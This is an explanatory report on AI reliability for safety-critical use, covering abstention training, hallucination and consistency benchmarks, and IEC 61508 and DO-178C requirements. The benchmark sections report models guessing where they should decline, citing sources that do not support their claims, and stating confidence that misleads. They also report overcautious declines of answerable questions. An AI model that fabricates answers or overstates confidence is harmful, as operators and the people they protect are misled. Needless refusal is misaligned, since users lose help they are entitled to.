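Δ = (highest logit of a token that starts an answer) − (highest logit of a token that starts an abstention)

If Δ is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. The margin Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models carried information about which questions they couldn't answer. But Δ was still zero or more for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

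The researchers then looked for the parts of the network that control the margin Δ. A model's final internal state is a sum of contributions from its attention heads and its other processing blocks, called MLPs, so each part raises or lowers Δ. They put a gate on each part, from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on), and left the model's parameters unchanged. A program adjusted the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. It then also pushed every gate towards 1 in one run and towards 0 in another. The circuit consisted of the parts whose gates resisted either push.

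The circuit contained 2% to 12% of the parts, depending on the model. Parts that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers, and parts that promote abstaining in later ones. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a tendency to answer builds up first and that the later correction is often too weak to reverse it.

To test this, they amplified each group by up to three times:

| | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
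|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Abstaining parts amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Answering parts amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% |

The intervention moved behaviour in the expected direction in all ten models, but it mostly exchanged one kind of mistake for the other, since the two percentages add up to about 62 in every row. Even when the researchers amplified the abstaining parts 1,000 times, the models answered some unanswerable questions.

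Switching parts off gave a less clear result. Without the abstaining parts, the models answered more often, as expected. But they also answered more often without the answering parts, and became much worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. This is confusing partly because of how the parts are labelled. The gating method sorts them by how their contribution differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, so an "answering" part doesn't always push towards an answer. The circuit clearly affects whether the models answer, but describing it as an early push and a late correction is a simplification.

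Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier to decide from the circuit's activity whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of Δ, and it reduced the share of answerable questions declined from 32.0% to 12.7%. If the test had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, as the published rates imply, the share of unanswerable questions answered fell only from about 30% to 24%. Most of the improvement therefore came from fewer needless refusals, but a safety engineer would care more about unsupported answers.

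The study doesn't cover wrong answers to questions that have an answer, such as a birthday or torque value the model doesn't know, even though facts like these are a major source of hallucination.

### Rewarding abstention

If a right-or-wrong reward teaches models to guess, developers can change the reward. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a fixed penalty for a mistake, and trained a separate model for each size of penalty. Besides the logic puzzles, they used difficult mathematics problems with a 4-billion-parameter model and medical examination questions with a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

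| Questions | Penalty | Answered | Wrong, out of all questions | Right, out of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0 | 99.9% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| Mathematics | 1 | 93.9% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| Mathematics | 10 | 65.6% | 2.8% | 95.8% |
| Medicine | 0 | 100.0% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| Medicine | 1 | 53.8% | 21.9% | 59.3% |
| Medicine | 2 | 21.1% | 5.2% | 75.5% |
| Medicine | 5 | 7.3% | 0.9% | 87.0% |

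The models made far fewer mistakes but also gave fewer correct answers. In mathematics, a penalty of 10 prevented about 9 wrong answers per 100 problems, but also about 26 right ones. In medicine, the model trained with a penalty of 5 answered about one question in 14, and 13% of those answers were still wrong. With a penalty of 10, it declined more than 99% of questions. This is sensible for a model that can rarely be 91% sure of an answer, but it would be no use to a doctor. A model with more medical knowledge could answer more questions at the same threshold.

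To test whether the models were declining the right questions, the researchers gave the declined mathematics problems to the model trained without a penalty. It solved only 34% of the problems that the penalty-1 model had declined and 75% of those that the penalty-10 model had declined, compared with 88% of all problems. Declining the penalty-10 model's problems was still right under the scoring rule, because attempting them would have lost about 1.7 points each on average.

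Asking again can recover some of the answers lost to abstention. Mohamadi and colleagues repeated each logic puzzle until the penalty-1 model answered, up to 64 times. The share it got right rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, but the share it got wrong also rose, from about 3% to about 7%. An operator who retries until the model answers would therefore undo much of the protection that abstention provides. Designers who rely on abstention for safety should limit retries or include them in the tests.

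### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A model could instead give an answer together with its confidence, and leave the decision to a rule outside the model. A method called RLCR trains models to do this. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the stated confidence, the reward is

y − (s − y)² = 2sy − s²

If a model states confidence s and its true chance of being right is c, its average reward is 2sc − s², which is highest when s = c. Overstating confidence therefore lowers the average reward. A model that is right 60% of the time averages 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, but 0.27 if it states 90%. The highest possible average is c², so becoming more accurate also raises the reward available.

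A model's stated confidence can be coarse. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found that its RLCR model reported only multiples of 0.1, although the instructions allowed more digits. If a model reports 0.9 for two answers, one 91% likely to be right and the other 94%, a rule outside the model cannot use those numbers to tell them apart.

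### Training one model for every threshold

Open-rubric tests need a single model that follows whatever threshold the question states. In an early attempt, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) put a random threshold in each training question and set the penalty to match, but the trained model declined to answer about as often at every threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success with a single model whose abstention rate varied by 8 percentage points across penalties, compared with 34 points across their separately trained models.

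He and colleagues traced the first failure to how GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, scores responses. GRPO generates several responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half of the responses are wrong and half abstain. At a threshold of t = 0.5 the rewards are −1 and 0, and at t = 0.9 they are −9 and 0. After the division, both pairs become −1 and +1, so the ninefold difference in the penalty disappears. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so the model received little information about the threshold.

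He and colleagues removed the division. The largest penalties then made training unstable, so they gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, keeping the ratio between the penalty and the reward for a right answer unchanged. With these changes, a 4-billion-parameter model did respond to the stated threshold. As the threshold t rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate over eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was almost the same as after ordinary training.

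Open-rubric tests are meant to encourage this behaviour, but 81% is well short of the 90% required at the highest threshold. Training used no thresholds above 0.9, though He and colleagues tested up to 0.95 on competition mathematics and found that the trend continued. It is unknown whether the model would follow a threshold of 0.999.

### Teaching a model the edge of its knowledge

Another approach first estimates which questions a model can answer. *TIAR* (2026) describes earlier methods that fine-tune a model on examples labelled with "I don't know" as the correct response. These labels have to fit the particular model, because a question too hard for a small model may be easy for a larger one.

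During training, *REIN* (2026) samples several responses to each question to estimate whether the model can answer it. If any response is verifiably right, the method treats the question as within the model's ability and discourages abstention. This avoids teaching the model to abstain because of one bad attempt. However, a model that is right only once in many attempts would be a poor source of safety advice, and its designers might prefer it to decline.

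*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a paper on models that search for information, makes the reward for declining depend on the estimated chance of success. If the adjusted chance is q, the expected reward is q for answering and 1 − q for declining, so answering is the better choice when q is above one half. The method lowers the reward for declining if the model declines too often. A threshold of one half may suit a search assistant, but most safety functions would need a much higher one.

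These methods use questions with known answers to find the limits of a model's knowledge, but in deployment the model has to recognise those limits on questions nobody has tested it on.

### Does abstention carry over to unfamiliar questions?

Some evidence from medicine is encouraging. Mohamadi and colleagues trained their models on short medical questions and then tested them on long descriptions of patients from a different examination. With a penalty of 5, the model was right on 85.7% of the new questions it answered, close to its 87.0% on the short ones. But it answered only 5.6% of the 1,273 new questions, or about 71, and got about 10 of those wrong. With a penalty of 1, it answered more of the new questions, 76% instead of 54%, and its wrong answers rose from 22% to 33% of all questions.

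The classifier built by Nguyen and colleagues also kept part of its advantage on two new sets of questions. Its decisions were better than those based on the sign of Δ for every model they tested, by an average of 6.9 percentage points. On one of the sets, SelfAware, its decisions were still wrong for at least a fifth of the questions.

Results on obscure facts are much worse. He and colleagues trained their models on mathematics and on HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. They measured how far accuracy fell below the stated threshold, averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. The table shows this shortfall in percentage points for their 30-billion-parameter models.

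| Benchmark | Ordinary training | RLCR | He and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 22.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 10.8 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| AA-Omniscience (facts from many fields) | 26.5 | 27.0 | 20.9 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 37.2 | 36.7 | 36.8 |

The model learned to follow the threshold in competition mathematics but not on SimpleQA-Verified, where it was right 8.3% of the time when it had to answer every question. If it had declined questions at random, its accuracy would have stayed at 8.3% and the average shortfall would have been 37.5 points, almost the same as the measured 36.8. The model made fewer false statements than the one with ordinary training because it abstained more often, but it was hardly any better at choosing which questions to answer.

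He and colleagues suggest that mistakes on such questions usually come from missing facts, which leaves the model little basis for telling a right answer from a wrong one. But in mathematics, attempting a solution can reveal an error. A maintenance assistant will get both kinds of question, and its success on calculations is weak evidence that it will not invent a part number.

An average over many questions can hide this weakness. When He and colleagues pooled all the questions from their eight benchmarks, the 30-billion-parameter model's shortfall was 0.1 percentage points, because the larger and easier benchmarks dominated. When they weighted each benchmark equally, the shortfall was 8.3 points. An engineer who sets a threshold of 0.9 therefore has to measure accuracy at that threshold separately for each kind of question the system will face, including questions about equipment absent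 from the training data.

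## How consistent and truthful current models are

The best models now answer 96% to 98% of simple questions correctly on a single attempt. They do worse when they have to be correct on every one of several attempts, or on every version of a question. For harder factual questions, published hallucination rates range from 4% to more than 80%. Some of that range comes from real differences between models, and some from researchers dividing the number of false statements by different totals.

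### Why averages mislead

Suppose a model has a 98% chance of answering a question correctly and each attempt is independent. The chance that four attempts are all correct is 0.98⁴, or about 92%. For 100 attempts, it is about 13%.

Researchers therefore use two measures. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits work in which someone can check the results and keep a good one, such as a program that comes with tests. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is closer to what a safety function needs. If a model is right c times in n attempts, the estimates are

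pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Take a model that is right five times out of six. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six attempts. All 15 include a right answer, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five of them leave out the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 33%.

The average score doesn't determine pass^k. A model that averages 98% might fail each question 2% of the time, or it might always answer 98 of 100 questions correctly and always fail the other two. In the second case pass^4 is still 98%, and an engineer could find the two questions and design around them. The two cases can only be distinguished by running each question repeatedly.

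### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 prompts that most people can solve. In one, the model has to look at a picture and count the coffee mugs at the front with no steam rising from them.

The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has an original prompt, called the seed, and three variants with different names, clause order or pictures. The right answer may change from one variant to the next, but the skill and the difficulty should stay the same. Each model answered every prompt six times, without search or other tools. If it was right cⱼ times on prompt j, its score for the family is

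family pass^4 = Πⱼ C(cⱼ, 4)/C(6, 4)

with the product taken over the four prompts. This estimates the chance that 16 answers, four to each prompt, are all right. A model that is right every time on three of the prompts and five times out of six on the fourth scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 33%. The published figure is the average over all 136 families.

| Model | One attempt | Four out of four, same prompt | Family pass^4 |
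|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models average 85.8% on family pass^4. All five score 100% if one success in the 16 attempts is enough, so they can succeed on every family but don't do so every time. With only 136 families, the margins of error for these models are 4 to 6 percentage points, and the order of neighbouring models is uncertain.

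GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy barely drops when it has to answer the same prompt correctly four times. If its errors were spread evenly across prompts, its accuracy would drop from 97.8% to about 91%, so the errors must fall mostly on the same few prompts each time. Its accuracy drops more when it has to answer a family of four different prompts correctly, because the whole family fails if it contains one of those prompts.

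Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and the rest came from prompts it sometimes got right. Asking again or taking a vote could help only with the prompts it sometimes got right. The models ran at their providers' default settings, which normally include random sampling. A deterministic setup would remove the variation, but the model would then fail some of these prompts every time.

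Failing one prompt was only weakly linked to failing the others in its family. For the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on just one prompt and solved the other three on every attempt. An engineer who tests one version of a task and finds no errors therefore has only limited evidence that the model will handle similar versions.

Different companies' models also tended to fail the same prompt. In one family of four spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. It produced 78 wrong answers out of 108, compared with 11 wrong answers for the other three combined. A second model from another supplier may therefore be a weaker check than it appears, because its errors are not independent of the first model's.

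### Errors in vision

About 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading a picture. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). A language model sorted the errors into these groups, and a second model assigned 84% of them to the same groups as the first. Picture-reading mistakes were common partly because 58% of the prompts include an image. But vision scores were also lower when each category was scored separately. Claude Fable 5.2 had a family pass^4 of 83.3% on mathematical and rule-following tasks and 62.4% on vision, while GPT-6.2 Astra had 98.3% and 90.2%.

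More reasoning helped far more on mathematical tasks than on vision tasks. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. If a model misreads a gauge, reasoning for longer from that reading won't correct it.

The reasoning setting also affects performance on text, more for some models than others. GPT-6.2 Astra's overall score fell from 92.4% to 74.3% at low effort, while Gemini 4 Neon's hardly changed. An engineer who lowers the setting to meet a response deadline has to test the model again.

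In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked, or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a riddle after the researchers had changed the key condition. It could make the same mistake with a plant procedure that differs in one step from the industry's usual one.

### Questions chosen to trip models

Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. They applied a similar filter to the variants. The scores therefore don't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions, where failures are probably rarer. The filter is less of a problem for comparing current models, since 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished collecting prompts.

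The human comparison is also limited. Four people tried each seed, and the researchers kept only the seeds that at least three of them solved. On those seeds, individuals were right 90.8% of the time, using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. The best models scored higher on a single attempt. The researchers didn't ask anyone to solve all four versions four times each, so the study doesn't show that models are less consistent than humans. It does show that a model with near-perfect average scores still fails on some easy tasks, and that people may not expect those failures.

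### Reliability when models act

The exam covers single answers, whereas Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested agents, which take many steps and use tools. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for simulated airline customers. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also tried five paraphrases of each instruction and made tools fail at random with a probability of 0.2. After each task, the agent rated its confidence.

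These are the main metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Metric | Formula | Newer models compared with older ones |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed | Still low, little gain |
| Prompt robustness | accuracy on paraphrases ÷ accuracy on originals, at most 1 | Modest gain |
| Fault robustness | accuracy with tool faults ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 | Near the maximum for most models |
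| Calibration | 1 − Σ (n_b/N) · \|y_b − c_b\| | Clear gain |
| Discrimination | share of success–failure pairs in which the success had higher confidence | Gain on τ-bench, none on GAIA |
| Compliance | share of tasks without a rule violation | Clear gain |

To measure calibration, the researchers group tasks by the agent's stated confidence. The score is 1 minus the mean gap between each group's average confidence and its success rate, weighted by the number of tasks in the group. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on 60 tasks and succeeds on 75% of them, then reports 50% confidence on another 40 and succeeds on half. The first group has 60% of the tasks and a gap of 0.15, and the second has no gap, so the agent's calibration is 1 − 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.91.

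An agent that assigned its confidence at random would score 0.5 on discrimination. On GAIA, discrimination got worse in some of the newest models even as calibration improved, so their confidence became less useful for deciding which results an operator should check.

Overall reliability, which averages the consistency, robustness and predictability scores, rose moderately on τ-bench over 24 months and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task, so its runs differ more. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action across runs but in different orders, which makes their behaviour harder to audit.

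Newer models do much better on the exam. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% on family pass^4, and its successor scored 73.7%. This doesn't contradict the Princeton results, because the two metrics measure different things, and an engineer needs both. Family pass^4 goes up whenever a model gets more accurate, whereas a task that fails every time still gets full marks on the Princeton metric.

The Princeton results have several weaknesses. The researchers ran each task only five times. A task that an agent has an even chance of solving should score 0 for consistency, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average by chance. The τ-bench results come from just 26 tasks, because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. Removing the faulty tasks made the agents look better calibrated, since an agent appears overconfident when it solves a task but is marked wrong because of an error in the answer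 key. The researchers used only one software setup for each set of tasks, and the newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5, now have successors.

Rabanser and colleagues also score how well agents avoid harm. They multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, where the most serious count as 1, and subtract the result from 1. An agent that does something disastrous on one task in 100 and commits no other violations would score 0.99. Because rare disasters barely lower the score, the researchers leave it out of the overall average and treat it as a separate limit.

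### What a hallucination rate divides by

AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is one of the main current benchmarks for false statements. The original set has 6,000 questions in law, health, engineering and other fields (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). One is about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton. The reference answer is 24.8, so "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. The models have no documents or search and are instructed to answer only if they are confident.

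Let c be the number of correct answers, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstentions. The benchmark has two main scores:

net score = 100 · (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly, including those it declines. A model that gets 99 questions right and one wrong therefore has a hallucination rate of 100%, while one that declines every question has a rate of 0%.

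Scores have risen quickly. In 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best scored 4.8. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with a net score of 67. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the comparison probably understates the progress.

Gemini 4 Carbon has one of the lowest hallucination rates. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, attributes that figure to the same benchmark, and Artificial Analysis lists the model at 4% on the same measure, using its usual definition. When the model didn't give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one 4.2% of the time and otherwise abstained or was partly right. The figure is therefore not the share of all the model's answers that are false.

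Voss also reports that Carbon answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, which sets limits on its other error rates. Fable's accuracy of 79% and its net score together imply that about 12% of its answers were wrong.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right, out of all questions | 79% | at least 45% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | about 12% | at most 2.3% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | about 57% | 4.2% |
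| Wrong, out of all right and wrong answers | about 13% | at most 4.9% |

The model with the best net score has a hallucination rate above 50%. This is partly because it answers so many questions correctly that few are left in the denominator, but it also guesses more often than Carbon on questions it can't answer correctly. The last row is the most useful for an operator reading an answer on a screen, because it gives the chance that the answer is wrong.

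The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. With the nine-point penalty for a 90% threshold, Fable would score about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 and Carbon at least 24. As with the rescored SimpleQA results, nobody told the models about the larger penalty. Still, the best model on the leaderboard may be the wrong choice for a task where mistakes have serious consequences.

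A low hallucination rate also doesn't show that a model has much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%. Artificial Analysis deliberately chose difficult questions, so a model's share of wrong answers would differ on the questions that staff at a particular plant ask.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

Answers to short factual questions are easier to grade than the long answers people usually get. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote 950 questions to open conversations about legal cases, medical guidelines, research papers and programming. Another language model added two follow-up questions to each conversation. The models being tested had to cite a source for every factual claim. A checking program looked up a sample of the sources, read them in full where it could, and marked a claim as hallucinated if the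 source didn't exist or didn't support it. For programming, it counted the share of responses that used a package or function that doesn't exist.

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 38.2% |

These averages over the four subjects can't be compared with the 4.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon, because they are mostly calculated per claim, and a long answer contains many claims. Some of the claims may also be true but have the wrong citation. The models are from an earlier generation. Newer models in the same families hallucinated less in the study, so current rates are probably lower.

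The most useful result for engineers is that web search removed most of Opus 4.5's bad references but still left many claims that went beyond their sources. On research questions, search cut the share of its claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share with content the source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, the share with unsupported content was 51.6% even with search. Fan and colleagues note that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, so some of these errors come from the search tool. A maintenance assistant with the same weakness would cite the right manual but give a torque value that isn't in it, and a reviewer who checked only that the manual exists would miss the error.

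In the three subjects with citations, models made more errors later in the conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from a model's first answer reappeared in later ones. In programming, models made fewer errors as the conversation went on, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower.

In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked the models short questions about obscure or invented things. The models often declined to answer when a painting or paper didn't exist, but tended to guess about real ones that few people have written about. The researchers suggest that a model has picked up some trace of a real item, enough to prompt a guess. By the same reasoning, asking about a rare but real valve type could be more dangerous than asking about a made-up one.

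The checking program also makes errors. In a sample of just over 120 claims, it agreed with human judges on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while the two humans agreed with each other on 92.5%. Differences of a few percentage points between models are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

### Answers that change from day to day

Most benchmarks test a model once, or several times in quick succession. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID. Many of the answers were accurate throughout. In a handful of cases the chatbots were clearly inconsistent, and one stopped giving a coherent answer at all.

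Chatbots also presented outdated information as current. When rules differed between the four nations of the UK, several gave one nation's rules as if they applied across the UK. There is a similar risk with equipment that comes in several versions, each with its own limits.

The study has too few questions to give a failure rate. It also can't show whether an answer changed because of random sampling, rounding, new search results or an update by the provider. Users of a public chatbot can't tell these causes apart either, which is a reason to treat a test as evidence only of how the chatbot behaved that day.

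### What these tests leave unmeasured

A safety function has to work when a specific demand occurs, such as pressure passing 2.6 bar in a vessel. None of these benchmarks draws its questions from the demands that a real plant would produce. Kelly and colleagues selected prompts that had caused models to make errors, and Artificial Analysis selected difficult factual questions. The benchmarks' percentages can't be converted into a probability of failure on demand, which safety standards set targets for. They also don't cover the conditions in which demands tend to arise, when several alarms may be sounding and a sensor may already have failed.

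Most of the scores also treat all mistakes as equally serious. In 40% of the failed cases in *Humanity's First Exam*, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Such an error is minor when counting coffee mugs but could be fatal when counting open valves. Rabanser and colleagues do grade severity, but they grade mistakes such as a wrong refund and use another language model as the judge.

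The benchmarks score missing answers differently. The exam counts a refusal as a failure, and Claude Opus 5.5's family pass^4 would rise from 63.0% to 67.4% if refusals and other missing answers counted as correct. AA-Omniscience doesn't penalize abstaining. For a safety function, the right treatment depends on the machine. Stopping when the model gives no answer is safe for a press but impossible for an aircraft in mid-air. An engineer would need separate rates for wrong, missing and late answers, and these studies don't test whether an answer arrives before a deadline.

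Tests also rarely measure consistency and truthfulness together. Artificial Analysis scores models on a single pass through its questions, so its scores don't show whether a model that invents a heating value for coal coke would give the same number if asked again. If it would, asking twice won't reveal the error, and two operators who compare answers will take the match as confirmation.

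## What safety standards require and how language models fit them

Safety standards limit how often a safety function may fail. They also require developers to specify what the software must do, trace every part of it to that specification, and control each later change. A language model can meet a few of these requirements, but others were written for a different kind of software.

### From a hazard to a safety case

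Developers begin with a hazard analysis, which determines what the safety function must do, such as opening a valve on a pressure vessel in time. A risk assessment then determines how reliably it must do so. IEC (2022) describes a plant where, without a safety function, an accident would kill one person about every 10 years. A function that fails once in 80 demands would reduce the frequency to about one death every 800 years. The required reduction sets the safety integrity level (SIL), which is SIL 1 in this case.

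IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, lists development techniques and grades each one for each integrity level, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". Engineers verify the result of each stage against the previous stage, then validate the whole system against its safety requirements.

In many industries, developers then write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* sets out part of one for a car that a language model helps to control. It considers the hazard of delayed steering, which could occur if the model is slow or doesn't do what the driver intended. Writing out the argument showed that the evidence on both points was incomplete.

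### Failure targets

IEC 61508 has two scales. If a safety function has to act no more than about once a year, the target is its average probability of failing when needed. If it acts more often or continuously, the target is the rate of dangerous failures per hour. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) lists the on-demand targets:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous operation |
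|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 limit as a failure probability below 10⁻⁵, which doesn't match either scale. A SIL 4 function that operates on demand may fail up to once in 10,000 demands.

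For large aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart, EASA, expect each catastrophic failure condition to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The figure comes from historical accident rates. Serious accidents used to occur about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided this rate equally among them to get 10⁻⁹ for each.

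The lowest target, SIL 1, is not very strict, since a function that works on 95% of demands falls within its range. The best models answer more than 95% of simple questions correctly, but those questions are not demands from a real plant. Failures in the rest of the chain, such as the sensor and the valve, also count towards the permitted failure rate, and the developer must follow the methods that IEC 61508 prescribes for SIL 1.

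### Why engineers assure software through its development

A valve fails because it corrodes or wears out, and engineers can estimate how often from records of similar valves. Software doesn't wear out. If a programmer types a pressure limit as 26 bar instead of 2.6, every copy of the program, including one on a second computer, will fail whenever the pressure passes 2.6 bar.

IEC 61508 calls this a systematic failure, meaning one that follows deterministically from its cause and that engineers can remove only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or a similar factor. According to the IEC, designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures, and the growing importance of systematic failures led to the idea of integrity levels.

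It is hard to estimate how many mistakes remain in a program, so standards prescribe ways to avoid and find them. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has five levels, from A (failure could be catastrophic) to E (failure has no effect on safety). Developers must meet 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D. None of the levels corresponds to a failure rate.

Language models complicate the division between systematic and random failures. If a deterministic model gives a wrong dose for a certain prompt, it will do so every time, which is a systematic failure. If the software draws tokens at random, the same prompt may give the wrong dose once in 50 runs. The error then looks like a random failure caused by wear, although it comes from the design.

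*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) proposes giving the AI part of the allowance for random failures. IEC's valve function must reduce risk by a factor of 150, so it may fail on at most 0.67% of demands. If the sensor and valve together account for 0.40%, the model may cause a dangerous failure on at most 0.27% of demands, or about one in 370. This gives engineers a clear target, but they would still have to show that the model meets it, and testing alone can rarely prove very low failure rates.

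### Specification and traceability

"Open the valve within two seconds at 2.6 bar" is a complete requirement because a tester can tell whether the system met it. ISO/IEC TR 5469 explains that in machine learning, the choice of training data replaces a written specification of behaviour. In its example, a system must detect every pedestrian on a road. That goal is easy to state, but a developer would have to define "pedestrian" in a way that covers cases such as a person in a wheelchair.

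Developers can completely specify the form of a language model's output, for example by requiring one of 12 valve states and rejecting anything else. But they can't specify the correct state for every message an operator might type, because there is no complete list of possible messages. If the input is also restricted to a form with fixed fields, they can specify the correct output, but then an ordinary program could usually do the job.

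Traceability means that engineers can follow each safety requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Tracing code back to requirements reveals functions that nobody asked for. Under DO-178C, developers must remove or justify code that they can't trace to a requirement. A general-purpose model used to classify valve reports can also write poems and plan holidays, and engineers can't remove those abilities and keep the rest. They also can't identify the parameters that make the model recognise a stuck valve.

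An annex of TR 5469 reviews the techniques in IEC 61508-3 and marks most forms of traceability as applicable to AI. But the annex covers only the parts of an AI system that existing standards can already handle, such as matrix multiplication libraries. These parts usually don't include the learned parameters.

The same problem arises when engineers use a model as a design tool. Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, point out that every design decision must be traceable and justified, but a model gives limited insight into its reasoning and sources. The problem is easier to solve here because an engineer can check a proposed design, write an independent justification for it, and trace the finished code in the usual way.

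### Structural coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests exercise. At Level C of DO-178C, tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also produce both outcomes of every decision. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

Suppose that the motor of the machine with the rotating blade may run only if the cover is closed and someone is pressing the start button. Three tests are enough:

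| Test | Cover closed | Button pressed | Motor runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the cover, and tests 1 and 3 differ only in the button. If a programmer had left out the cover, test 2 would fail.

This method assumes that a program's statements and decisions determine its behaviour, but a language model's behaviour depends mostly on its parameters. The code that runs the model performs much the same multiplications and additions for every prompt, and TR 5469 notes that deep networks don't typically have branching statements. A handful of prompts could therefore cover most of the code, and a developer could reach 100% coverage while knowing almost nothing about how the model will answer other prompts.

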